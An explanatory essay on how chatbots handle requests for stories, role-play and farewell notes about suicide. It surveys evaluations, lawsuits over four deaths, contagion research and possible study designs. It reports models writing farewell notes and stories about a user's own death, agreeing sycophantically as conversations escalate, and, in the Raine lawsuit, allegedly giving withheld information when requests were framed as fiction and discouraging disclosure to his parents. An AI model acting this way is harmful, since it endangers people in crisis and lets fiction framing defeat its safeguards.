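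A test of 650 conversations can't rule out rare failures that would matter across a large number of users. If a model endorsed suicide in none of them, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 220 (the upper end of a 95% interval). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, which was about 1.2 million people at the time. One failure in 220 would affect about 5,500 of them a week. The true number is probably lower, because Transluce made many of its simulated users harder to handle than ordinary ones, and OpenAI describes its own estimate as rough.

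### Stories, role-play and farewell notes

The newer models did less well with creative writing and role-play about suicide. They would still write a piece even when details suggested it was about the user's own death. In the few remaining cases where they gave practical help with preparing for death, they tended to help with things like farewell notes. Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task.

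Suppose a woman mentions early in a conversation that a friend is taking her cat for good, and a little later that she has stopped answering messages. Then she asks for a short story about a woman who finds her cat a new home and writes to everyone she loves. A friend who had followed the whole conversation would ask her whether she was thinking about suicide, even though the request is ordinary on its own and a good writing assistant would start thinking about the opening line.

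Transluce calls this kind of writing a grey area. Clinicians have good reason to think encouraging someone to die is harmful, but nobody has tested how a story affects the person who asked for it. The story might strengthen a suicide plan, or it might be how this woman manages to tell someone about it. A model also can't confirm that the story is about her. If it refuses every such request, it will also turn away novelists and bereaved people, and it may end the only conversation in which she has mentioned any of this.

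Transluce's interactive report lists each model's rates for endorsing suicide and for creative writing. A lower rate is always better for endorsing suicide, but not necessarily for creative writing, because a model could reach zero by refusing every story with a death in it, which few people would call an improvement. The rates also depend on which simulated users Transluce included, so they are useful for comparing two models tested with the same simulated users, but they don't estimate the share of real users who receive such a story.

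Language models increasingly urge the user to seek support but still write the story or note in the same reply. Axios describes this as an improvement on older systems, which were more likely to produce the harmful text without expressing concern, but points out that adding a hotline doesn't solve the problem.

A reply might open with two kind sentences and a crisis number, then continue with 600 words in which a character with the user's troubles finds peace by dying. If each reply got a single score, this one could pass or fail depending on whether the judge was asked about the offer of help or the story. Transluce scores the behaviours separately, so it can record both. But the scores can't show which part affects the reader more. Someone who calls the number may be better off than if the model had simply refused, while someone who skips to the story gets little from the first two sentences.

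Models don't reliably offer the number either. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) describes other research that found chatbots good at noticing distress but frequently unable to refer users to help. This doesn't contradict Transluce, since referral rates can rise a good deal and still be too low.

The companies responded to Transluce's findings in general terms. OpenAI said there was encouraging progress and more work under way, Google said that Gemini continued to improve, and Anthropic pointed to its training and to classifiers, programs that look for signs of crisis and bring up support. None of the statements Axios quoted mentions creative writing.

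### Conversations that get worse

A model may answer the first request for a story carefully and the eighth much less carefully. To study such changes, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues built SIM-VAIL, a system described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026). They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance, help with a risky action, or having their distress glorified, to create 30 characters. Each character had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total.

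Each conversation lasted at most ten turns, with one message from each side per turn. After every turn, a judge model scored the chatbot's reply for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The scores rose as conversations went on. They rose more gradually for simulated users with depression than for those with mania or psychosis. They rose earlier and more sharply when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or have their experiences glorified. The wish for glorification is the closest SIM-VAIL comes to a person who wants their own death to sound beautiful, although it didn't test fiction as such. Scores were significantly lower for simulated users who were psychologically healthy but wanted the same six things.

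Weilnhammer and colleagues think that ordinary supportive behaviour explains much of the risk. Agreeing with people and taking their feelings seriously is usually kind, but it can reinforce the thinking that keeps someone ill. They call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, and found that intervening when a conversation first began to escalate reduced the risk.

The same thing could happen in fiction. A user says the ending feels too hopeful to be honest, and the model agrees and darkens it. The user says this is the first version that feels true, and the model praises the user's instinct. Each reply is something a good co-writer might say, but by the sixth, the main character has no way out.

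The rise in the scores can't be attributed to length alone, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to try to provoke a failure, which most real users don't do. A chatbot's replies may have become worse because the user was pushing harder. Another bias would make the rise look smaller. A conversation ended once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so some of the worst conversations were missing from the later turns.

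The judge model agreed with individual clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.49 and 0.41). This is reassuring about the judge, but it also means trained people often disagree about which replies are concerning. They may disagree even more about stories, where a bleak sentence can be good writing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's score, but the two aren't strictly comparable because GPT-5's came from the original set-up. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, with Grok as the exception. Later models have overtaken all nine.

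Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role-plays that 50 licensed clinicians designed for the company Mpathic, which tested six models with them. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. Transluce found much the same with simulated users, so the pattern is less likely to result only from one language model talking to another. A request for a story is often one of these ambiguous cases.

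### What a simulation measures

All these tests measure what a model writes but not how the writing affects a reader. A simulated user has no mood that a poem could worsen. If it replies that it feels calmer, that reply is a language model's prediction of what such a person would say, and the prediction might be wrong.

Even a realistic simulation can't show what a person would do after an exchange. In SIM-VAIL, clinicians rated only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial and thought 44% seemed genuine. They were judging whether a person might plausibly write such messages. Since the users were simulated, there was no one to follow up to see whether they slept badly, rang a friend or attempted suicide.

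Tests are also shorter than the conversations of people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Stanford Researchers Analyzed 391,562 AI Chatbot Messages. What They Found Is Disturbing* (Small, 2026) describes a study of the chat records of 19 such people.

| Source of the conversations | Who supplied the user's side | Conversations | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 157 simulated users | Over 50,000 | About 20 messages |
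| SIM-VAIL | 30 simulated users | 810 | 8 turns, or 16 messages |
| Mpathic | Role-plays designed by clinicians | 300 | 10 to 15 turns, or 20 to 30 messages |
| Stanford | 19 people who reported harm | 4,761 | About 82 messages |

The 19 people averaged about 250 conversations each. If replies get worse over ten turns, they may get worse still over 80 messages, or over months in which the user returns to the same story. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in long conversations. But the 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, so their conversations are probably longer and stranger than most.

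MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes how researchers simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 publicly reported cases in which conversations with a chatbot had worsened someone's symptoms. One of the researchers, Pat Pataranutaporn, presents this as a first step in the absence of better data and good studies of people. The method is useful for testing whether newer models would repeat a known failure, but it can't show how common the failure is, because the 18 cases were ones that reporters had chosen to cover.

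Reviewers have found the same gap in research on chatbots and mental health as a whole. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) summarises a review in *npj Digital Medicine* that narrowed 3,137 papers to 119 and listed 22 types of harm. The reviewers found that the frequency and effects on users were unclear for several widely discussed problems, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

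Simulations are still worth running because they can reveal a dangerous reply before a person in crisis receives it and show whether a new model is better than the last. Testers are also moving beyond emergencies, which were the focus of most earlier evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI worked with more than 80 mental health experts on the benchmark, which covers a wider range of conversations. People writing about death are often not in an emergency, at least when they start.

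### Four deaths

The most familiar evidence about real people comes from deaths reported in the news. Four of these deaths involved a creative text, a farewell text or role-play.

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old man from Colorado, died by suicide in late 2025. His mother sued OpenAI in January 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had turned a children's book he loved into a lullaby about his own death. Her complaint quotes his conversations, but her side chose the quotations, and the claim that the lullaby contributed to his death is an allegation. OpenAI called the situation very tragic and said it was reviewing the complaint.

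Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions AI remains a liability research finds* summarises the lawsuit his parents filed that August. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him about methods and discouraged him from telling them. They also say it offered to help with a farewell note, and gave him some information it would otherwise have withheld because he presented his requests as fiction. OpenAI called his death tragic but denied responsibility. It argued in court that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

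In December 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that the full conversations in the wrongful-death cases against OpenAI were not public and that none of the cases had reached trial (quoted in Currier, 2025). The Raine family's lawyers had given the newspaper an analysis of Adam's account. OpenAI still faced several lawsuits over suicides when Transluce published its evaluation the following August.

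Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in early 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, made the case public through an essay rather than a lawsuit. Reiley read the conversations months after the death and reported that her daughter had asked ChatGPT to improve a farewell letter to her parents. By Reiley's account, ChatGPT had also advised her daughter to seek professional help, so this is another case of help and harm from the same model. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Rottenberg had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend about her suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's general position, given in response to the 2025 test with invented teenagers, is that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact professionals or people they trust.

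Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months using Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, to role-play with a chatbot based on a television character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the role-play had contributed to his death. Character.AI expressed sorrow and contested the lawsuit, arguing in part that free speech protections covered the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, which ends the lawsuit without a finding about what caused his death.

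Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings and that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories. If that is right, the records of such role-play may be sold, and a new owner could decide whether researchers can study them.

### Why the cases can't show cause

In all four cases, a person in distress used a chatbot and later died by suicide. Nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot, and there is no comparison group.

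Coincidence alone would produce many such deaths. Among ten million American chatbot users with the same suicide risk as everyone else (about 10.5 deaths per million people a month), about 105 would die by suicide every month, or 1,260 a year, even if chatbots had no effect. Some would have talked to a chatbot about death shortly beforehand, because people who are thinking about death talk about it. Even if chatbots prevented a tenth of these deaths, more than 1,100 a year would remain, and reporters could find disturbing conversations that preceded some of them.

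People who confide in chatbots are also more troubled than average to begin with. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress. *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes a survey of 1,500 young Americans in which 34% had done so, and links this use to more symptoms of anxiety and depression. The same self-selection occurs with self-harm content online, so the link is weak evidence that chatbots cause harm.

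Surveys can't settle the matter either. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), a RAND study found that 13.1% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 92.7% of them found the advice at least somewhat helpful. This is some evidence that most young users don't feel harmed. But a person can find advice helpful and still be worse off for following it, people who have died can't answer a survey, and a question about advice doesn't cover people who asked for a story instead.

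OpenAI argues that Adam Raine was already suicidal. If he was, his death is weaker evidence that ChatGPT made a healthy teenager suicidal, but ChatGPT could still have influenced whether he acted on his thoughts. Contagion research gives some reason to expect media to have the most effect on people who are already vulnerable. Prior illness does make it harder to tell what a chatbot contributed.

News coverage also distorts the record. A death reaches the news if the person left readable conversations, if relatives looked for them and were willing to speak, and if a reporter found the story striking. A lullaby about a man's own death is far more likely to interest a reporter than a dull exchange that did as much harm, and a conversation that persuaded someone to wait until morning rarely becomes news.

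News coverage of mental health crises linked to chatbots draws on a narrow selection of cases. A review of 71 articles found that they described only 36 cases, about two articles per person, so a regular reader may think there are many more cases than reporters have found. Those 36 cases, from several years, are very few compared with the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate. They are too few to show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. They also don't show that the problem is small, since relatives may never see the conversations.

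If the records quoted in these cases are accurate, models have written or edited texts of this kind for people who later died, including when the danger was visible in the conversation. That is enough reason to test new models for the same failure, and it makes some of the simulated scenarios harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

Better evidence would have to come from the companies' records. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes an information gap between companies, the public and independent researchers, and calls for laws to help close it. An inquest can sometimes obtain a person's records, as Molly Russell's did, but each inquest covers only one death.

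### Coverage as a source of contagion

News reports about these deaths could affect readers in the same way as other reports of suicide. Two of the four people were teenagers, and suicides have often risen most among younger people after publicised deaths. The coverage also continues for a long time, because each court filing leads to new reports.

When a newspaper prints what the model wrote, text meant for one person reaches many readers, some of them in crisis. Lawsuits make this more likely because a complaint has to describe the harm in detail, and journalists can quote freely from it. A complaint may also include information about methods that the reporter would never have sought.

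A news story that blames a suicide entirely on a chatbot carries its own risk. Reporting guidelines advise against giving a single cause for a suicide, and in Toronto, articles that presented suicide as inevitable were the most strongly associated with a later rise in suicides. A reader who has confided in the same chatbot might conclude from such a story that people like them don't recover.

Nobody appears to have measured whether suicides rise after coverage of these deaths. The average effect of ordinary reports is close to zero, and none of the four people was famous beforehand, so a large rise is unlikely. Heavy coverage may have a larger effect, as it seems to have had in New York before the First World War.

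Reporters can cover the subject without adding much to the risk. The public has good reason to know that a model helped someone write a farewell letter, that the company could see the conversation, and what the company changed afterwards, and reporters can explain all of this without printing the letter.

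## Can population findings be applied to one conversation?

Nobody has measured how a story written by a language model affects the suicide risk of the person who asked for it, so any estimate has to come from research on newspapers or television. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which an effect measured in one population holds in another, a subject they call transportability.

### The transport formula

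Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain the idea with an imaginary trial in Los Angeles. Researchers there assign a treatment at random and estimate its effect in each age group. They then want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects a 70-year-old in the same way in both cities, they don't need a second trial. They can take the Los Angeles result for each age group, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the products:

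P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, x is the treatment or other exposure, and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and Σ means adding up over all age groups. do(x) means everyone gets the exposure, including people who would never have chosen it. The only information needed from New York is how many people are in each group.

Age is an effect modifier in this example, a trait of the person or setting that changes the size or direction of an effect. The formula is simple, but it gives the right answer only under certain conditions. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, set them out for medical researchers. The original study has to be sound, and three further conditions matter most here:

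1. The exposure is the same in both populations.
2. Researchers have measured every effect modifier that is more common in one population than in the other.
3. Every kind of person in the new population also appears in the original data.

Adamson and colleagues advise researchers not to attempt the calculation when they can't reasonably meet such conditions. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers like to list reasons why a result might not carry over, because that looks prudent, but seldom spell out what would have to be true for it to carry over.

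### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the target of 1.13, which is the average ratio after a celebrity's suicide. Suppose vulnerable people have a monthly suicide risk of 20 per 100,000 and everyone else has a risk of 1 per 100,000. Exposure multiplies the vulnerable group's risk by 1.45 and doesn't change anyone else's.

| One million people | Vulnerable | Deaths in a month without exposure | Deaths in a month with exposure | Ratio |
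|---|---|---|---|---|
| General audience | 2% | 4 + 9.8 = 13.8 | 5.8 + 9.8 = 15.6 | 1.13 |
| People who request a story | 50% | 100 + 5 = 105 | 145 + 5 = 150 | 1.43 |

In each sum, the first number is deaths among vulnerable people and the second is deaths among everyone else. The effect on a vulnerable person is the same in both rows. The ratio is higher among people who request a story only because a larger share of them are vulnerable. Their row has 45 additional deaths, compared with 1.8 in the other. An analyst who applied the 13% figure directly to the requesters would expect about 14 additional deaths and miss more than two thirds of the 45.

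A ratio of 1.43 is still far too small to predict whether one person will die. It raises each vulnerable requester's risk that month from 20 to 29 per 100,000, so about one in 11,000 would die because of the story.

Nobody knows what share of real requesters are vulnerable. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate covers all users and counts only explicit signs. If the same share of requesters were vulnerable, the ratio in the example would be 1.01. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) screened 624 adults before they tried a mental health chatbot, and 13% reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. At 13%, the ratio would be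 1.34. Neither group closely matches people who ask for stories about suicide, who are probably at higher risk than the average user.

Suppose instead that a story lowers the vulnerable group's risk by 20%. Deaths in the general audience fall from 13.8 to 13, a ratio of 0.94. Deaths among requesters fall from 105 to 85, a ratio of 0.81. Both benefits and harms are larger in a population with many vulnerable people, so an error about the direction of the effect leads to far more deaths among requesters than in a general audience.

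A benefit is plausible. The trials of recovery stories found a benefit for more vulnerable people, and some users credit chatbots with keeping them alive. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) quotes a reader, bereaved by suicide, who valued being able to talk openly about feeling suicidal without anyone calling the police. But comments like this come only from people who survived, and they concern conversation rather than fiction.

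### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an association between groups also holds between individuals. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, point out that richer countries tend to have somewhat higher suicide rates (a correlation of 0.28), but within countries, poorer neighbourhoods nearly always have higher rates and poorer people are at greater risk. Someone who inferred from the national figures that richer people are at greater risk would be wrong. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives a more extreme example, using made-up data for 16 individuals in four groups, where two variables have a correlation of 0.998 between the group averages and almost none between the individuals.

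In 1950, the sociologist William Robinson showed that the same totals can come from many different arrangements of individuals, as *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains. Suppose that 400,000 of a region's million residents read a report of a suicide, and 16 residents die by suicide in the following month. If ten of the 16 had read the report, readers were 2.5 times as likely to die as other residents. If only four had, readers were half as likely to die. An ecological study records only the 400,000 readers and the 16 deaths, which are the same in both cases.

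This affects the worked example too, because the assumption that only vulnerable people respond was arbitrary. Each row of the next table uses a different assumption about who is affected. All four give the same rise in deaths in the general audience, from 13.8 to 15.6, so a study of that audience couldn't distinguish between them.

| Invented assumption about the effect | Deaths among a million requesters | Ratio |
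|---|---|---|
| Everyone's risk rises by the same amount, 1.8 per million | 105 to 106.8 | 1.02 |
| Everyone's risk rises by the same percentage, 13% | 105 to 118.7 | 1.13 |
| Only vulnerable people's risk rises, by 45% | 105 to 150 | 1.43 |
| Some vulnerable people's risk rises by 70%, while others' falls by 30% | 105 to 95 | 0.90 |

The last row needs some explanation. In the general audience, the text harms three quarters of the vulnerable people and helps one quarter. Among the requesters, it harms one fifth and helps four fifths, perhaps because people who find such stories useful are the ones who ask for them. The text therefore increases deaths in the general audience but decreases them among the requesters, even though no individual's response to it has changed.

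Data on individuals do not settle everything. Durkheim, the sociologist who doubted that imitation affected suicide rates, also found that Protestant areas had more suicides than Catholic ones. In principle, the extra deaths could all have been among Catholics living in the Protestant areas. Van Poppel and Day (1996), in *A Test of Durkheim's Theory of Suicide*, checked this with Dutch records from 1905 to 1910 that gave each dead person's religion. The recorded suicide rate of Catholic men was 47% of the Protestant rate, and that of Catholic women was 35%, which matched the pattern across areas. But the records listed far more Catholic deaths as sudden or of unknown cause, and van Poppel and Day concluded that this labelling explained the whole difference.

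*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the common belief that individual-level associations are automatically closer to the truth. For example, even if individuals who requested stories were more likely to attempt suicide, the link could be due to self-selection.

### Checking the conditions

Generated stories most clearly fail the condition of equal exposure. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* gives the example of a study that finds a large benefit from cycling because most of the rides happened to be on hills. A programme that has people cycle on flat ground won't reproduce that benefit, although both exposures are called cycling. "A story about suicide" covers at least as much variety. After a celebrity's suicide, a person may see dozens of reports of a real death over several days, whereas a user who asks for a story gets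 a page or two about an invented one. The same request can also produce a bleak story from one model and a hopeful one from another, so a result for one model might not apply to its successor.

When a death is in the news, a reader's friends and colleagues have heard about it too, and their reactions may matter as much as the report. Some may talk about the death with admiration, while others may notice that somebody is struggling and ask about it. Other people can't react to a private story in either way unless the user shows it to them.

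Population studies also can't meet the condition about effect modifiers. The formula needs a separate result for each group, and *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* excluded studies of subgroups to avoid selective reporting. Most of the studies it included didn't give the baseline risk, so the reviewers couldn't calculate absolute risks. They also say there is no single true effect, because the association probably varies with who has died, how people felt about them, and how responsibly the press reports the death. Several individual studies break deaths down by age and sex. But death records don't show whether a person had been thinking about suicide for years, took comfort from the thought, or had anyone to talk to, and these factors could easily matter more than age or sex.

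Adjusting for a rough substitute for the right trait can make an estimate worse. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language skills, which are correlated with age, instead of age itself. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill are of different ages and respond differently to the treatment. Reweighting by skill would then introduce an error into a result that needed no adjustment. Adjusting for who is "vulnerable" could fail in the same way. A newspaper reader and a chatbot user might have identical scores for suicidal ideation, while one is avoiding the subject and the other is trying to work through it by writing.

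The easiest condition for population studies to meet is that every group must appear in the original data. A national count of suicides covers everyone, including the sort of people who would now ask a chatbot for a story about death, but it doesn't identify them. Trials measure people's traits carefully but usually exclude those at acute risk, so their data include hardly anyone similar to a user in crisis.

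### Broadcast and generated text compared

Some of the differences between published and generated text would tend to raise the risk and others to lower it.

| | Newspaper report or television drama | Text from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Thousands or millions of people, most at low risk | Usually one person, whose risk may be high |
| Who chooses the content | Editors or scriptwriters | The user and the model together |
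| Whose death | A celebrity, a stranger or a fictional character | An invented character, or the user |
| Social proof | Strong if the death is real and widely discussed | Weak, since nobody else has read the text |
| Feedback | None while the person reads or watches | Each reply can respond to the last message |
| Chance to intervene | A printed helpline number, the same for everyone | The model can ask, change course or involve a person |

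Social proof is the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a sign of what is normal or acceptable. The lack of social proof in a generated story is probably the best reason to expect it to be less harmful than a news report. The first row is the best reason to expect a higher number of additional deaths per million readers, as in the worked example.

Feedback could help or harm the user, depending on what they ask for and how the model replies. In principle, the chance to intervene gives a model a clear advantage over a newspaper, whose editor can't tell which reader is in trouble. In practice, a model can miss that chance. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as a user gave more signs of risk, the opposite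 of what clinicians are taught to do. The researchers warn that a person could feel dismissed or abandoned, though they tested only this model and can't say how many others behave similarly.

### For and against borrowing the finding

One argument for applying contagion research to chatbots is that the main mechanisms of contagion, such as identification and normalisation, operate in the reader, whatever the medium. A generated story can include a character who shares the reader's job, age and troubles, which should make identification easier than with a film star. The German television serial also gives good reason to think that contagion doesn't require a real death.

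They can add that the stakes are high. If a story with a hopeless ending has even a small chance of doing harm, and a slightly different ending would serve the user just as well, a company has little reason to wait for proof. This is a good argument for changing particular features of a story when the user loses little by it, but a weaker one for refusing to write the story, because a refusal has its own risks, especially if the model also withdraws from the conversation.

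However, the evidence for contagion is strongest for celebrity suicides, and a generated story has no public model to imitate. According to Domaradzki, Wasserman reanalysed the front-page stories that Phillips had used and found a clear link with later suicides only when a celebrity had died. Stack calculated that highly publicised stories raised the national suicide rate by just 2.51%. If most real deaths on the front page of a national newspaper have no detectable effect, an invented death that one person reads about seems unlikely to have the effect of a celebrity's. The user also helps write the story, knows it isn't true and can change its ending, and writing about painful experiences helps some people.

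These objections rule out using 1.13, or any other number from the news studies, as an estimate for a chatbot user. They are much weaker against the idea that identification could influence someone who is already suicidal. Wasserman and Stack studied whole populations, in which a large effect on a few people would be almost invisible, and authorship protects a user only if they write something other than a bleaker version. The older research is therefore more useful for deciding which features to test than for estimating percentages.

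### Trials that compare ways of replying

Adamson and colleagues suggest collecting new data in the target population when researchers can't apply an existing result to it. For generated stories, that means studying people who already ask for them. No researcher should assign anyone a story that makes death attractive, but a trial comparing several reasonable replies would be ethical because clinicians don't know which is best.

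Suppose that adults who have asked a model for fiction about suicide agree to take part in a study. Each time they make such a request, the researchers randomly assign them to one of three kinds of reply. In the first, the model writes the story without mentioning any method and asks how the user is. In the second, it asks how the user is before offering to write a version in which something could still change. In the third, it explains that it won't write the story but keeps asking the user questions. Participants answer questions about suicidal ideation before the reply, just after it, a week later and a month later. To detect a difference as large as the one that recovery stories made for more vulnerable people (0.22 on the standardised scale), the researchers would need about 325 people for each kind of reply. They should also record earlier attempts, current ideation and the user's reason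 for wanting the story, because the transport formula uses separate results for each group.

Researchers can test the replies on simulated users first and drop any that go wrong. Safety monitoring becomes the hard part once real people are involved. The trial in *Proactively Delivered Digital Mental Health Support for Health Care Workers* had a three-member independent monitoring board. Staff promptly contacted anyone who reported suicidal ideation, trying up to three times within three days, and certain keywords triggered an automatic message with crisis resources. Keywords would be of little use in a trial of fiction about suicide because almost every conversation would contain them.

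Glasner and colleagues instead used a language model to read each complete conversation after it had ended, and clinicians followed up on the alerts. The clinicians first tried to reach people about 11 minutes after an alert on average, but they reached only 25 of the 81 people flagged in the first phase and 73 of 172 in the second. In a trial of stories, it would be better to check every message, because a bad turn could come halfway through. The researchers should also plan for the likelihood that most people won't answer the phone.

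Monitoring also changes the exposure. Someone who knows that a clinician may call could write more guardedly than they would alone at night, and the reader quoted by Speaking of Suicide valued a chatbot because it alerted nobody. Researchers would therefore have to extrapolate from even a good trial to ordinary use, and its results might be too favourable. This limitation is acceptable because the alternative is to watch people get worse without helping them.

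A trial of this size is too small to measure an effect on deaths, so it would have to use suicidal ideation as a surrogate endpoint. Pearl and Bareinboim show that surrogate endpoints need a different transport formula, because the exposure itself changes them. In their example, once researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers look for ways to lower it directly, and the relationships seen in the original study may no longer hold. Similarly, an AI company that trained its model to improve users' questionnaire scores could raise those scores without reducing deaths.

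### Linking conversations to health records

Researchers need health and death records to learn what happened to users after their conversations. An AI company could label conversations by type, for example as fiction about the user's own death, and pass the labels to an independent body. That body would match them with hospital and death records and give researchers a dataset without names or conversations. The anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce wouldn't be enough, because they can't be matched to a person's later medical history.

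Such a study is more feasible than it sounds because requesters may be at such high risk. Researchers would need about a million people in each group for a month, or roughly 83,000 for a year, to have a good chance of detecting the difference between the invented figures of 105 and 150 deaths. They would need about 71 million in each group for a month to detect the rise from 13.8 to 15.6 in a general audience. A study that counted hospital treatment for self-harm could be smaller still, because such treatment is much more common than suicide.

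Self-selection remains the main weakness. Researchers could compare each user's weeks with and without such stories. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a history of depression, but not the effect of a bad week that leads someone both to request a story and to harm themselves. The research would also intrude considerably on users' privacy, because these conversations are among the most personal things people write. Asking for consent would respect that privacy, but the people who agree may be less troubled than those who refuse.

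### Staggered policy changes

Companies often change how their models respond, usually for everyone at once. If a company instead introduced a new way of responding to stories about suicide one region at a time, in random order, researchers could compare regions that had the change with regions that didn't have it yet. A single change can coincide with an exam season or a celebrity's death, but a similar event is unlikely to occur in each region just as the change is introduced there. Ten of the 31 studies in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* made this general kind of comparison, using several places or events, so the statistical methods are well established.

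National suicide figures would be too coarse to detect such an effect. About 600 people die by suicide each month in a country of 50 million with roughly the current American suicide rate. If 100,000 residents requested such stories and the stories were as harmful as in the worked example, they would add four or five deaths, but chance alone often moves the monthly total by more than 20. Researchers would therefore need to combine the staggered change with linked records and follow the people who made these requests, including those whose requests the model refused.

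The design has an ethical advantage over a trial because nobody receives a reply the company wasn't already planning to introduce. But users in the later regions wait longer for what the company believes is a safer model. The delay is hard to defend if the old model sometimes encourages suicide, and much easier to defend if experts disagree about whether the new replies are better. Experts currently do disagree about replies to requests for fiction about the user's own death, so a company about to change its policy on such stories has a good opportunity to study the effects.

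## What should a model write, and for whom?

Journalists have had written guidelines on suicide for decades, and these are the closest thing to an existing set of rules for a language model. The best-known set is the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), which lists six things journalists should do and eight they should avoid.

Journalists should say where readers can get help, give accurate information about suicide and report stories of people who coped. They should also take particular care when reporting celebrities' deaths and interviewing bereaved people, and look after their own wellbeing. WHO recommends naming only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm a reader. It also discourages articles that contrast myths with facts, because people tend to remember the myths.

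Journalists are advised not to describe the method, identify the location, quote a farewell note, blame a single cause, or make suicide seem romantic, normal or a solution to problems. They are also advised to avoid prominent or repeated stories, sensational headlines, and photographs or recordings. If an editor decides that readers must know the method, the advice is to mention it once, in general terms, in the middle of the article.

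The organisation's 2019 guide for film and stage also advises against showing the method. It encourages writers to create characters who find ways to cope, to show friends and family helping, and to consider a warning before the programme starts. A scriptwriter can follow this advice more fully than a reporter, who can't change how a real story ended. A language model can also shape the story it writes, though the user may already have chosen the ending.

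### Do the guidelines work?

The most famous evidence comes from Vienna, where suicides by one method rose sharply from 1984 while newspapers reported them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and persuaded the press to stop reporting individual cases. Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess (1994) found that suicides by this method fell by 75% in the second half of that year and stayed low for five years. According to a later review of prevention measures, suicides and attempts by this method fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to three in the second.

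Chance would produce a fall that large less than once in 2,000 times. But the association acted when the numbers were at their highest, so they would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. A before-and-after comparison in one city also can't rule out the effect of other local changes. The original study found no significant link between press reports and clusters of these suicides, though we would expect one if the reports were triggering them. Still, it is hard to explain five low years as a return to normal. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a 2013 review, found no other site where anyone had tested reporting guidance of this kind.

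Researchers later estimated that Austria had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines (95% interval 13 to 149), with most of the fall in the area where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This reduction is about twice the yearly number of suicides and attempts by the Vienna method at its peak, so much of it must have involved other suicides. Either better reporting helped more widely, or something else was also lowering the rate.

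Evidence from other countries is clearer about how media guidelines affect reporting than about how they affect suicides. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, articles were 1.33 times as likely to leave out the method (1.15 to 1.53). For example, if 45% of articles had left it out before, about 60% would do so afterwards. Journalists also gave more accurate information and attributed suicide to a single cause less often, but most other reporting practices showed no clear change.

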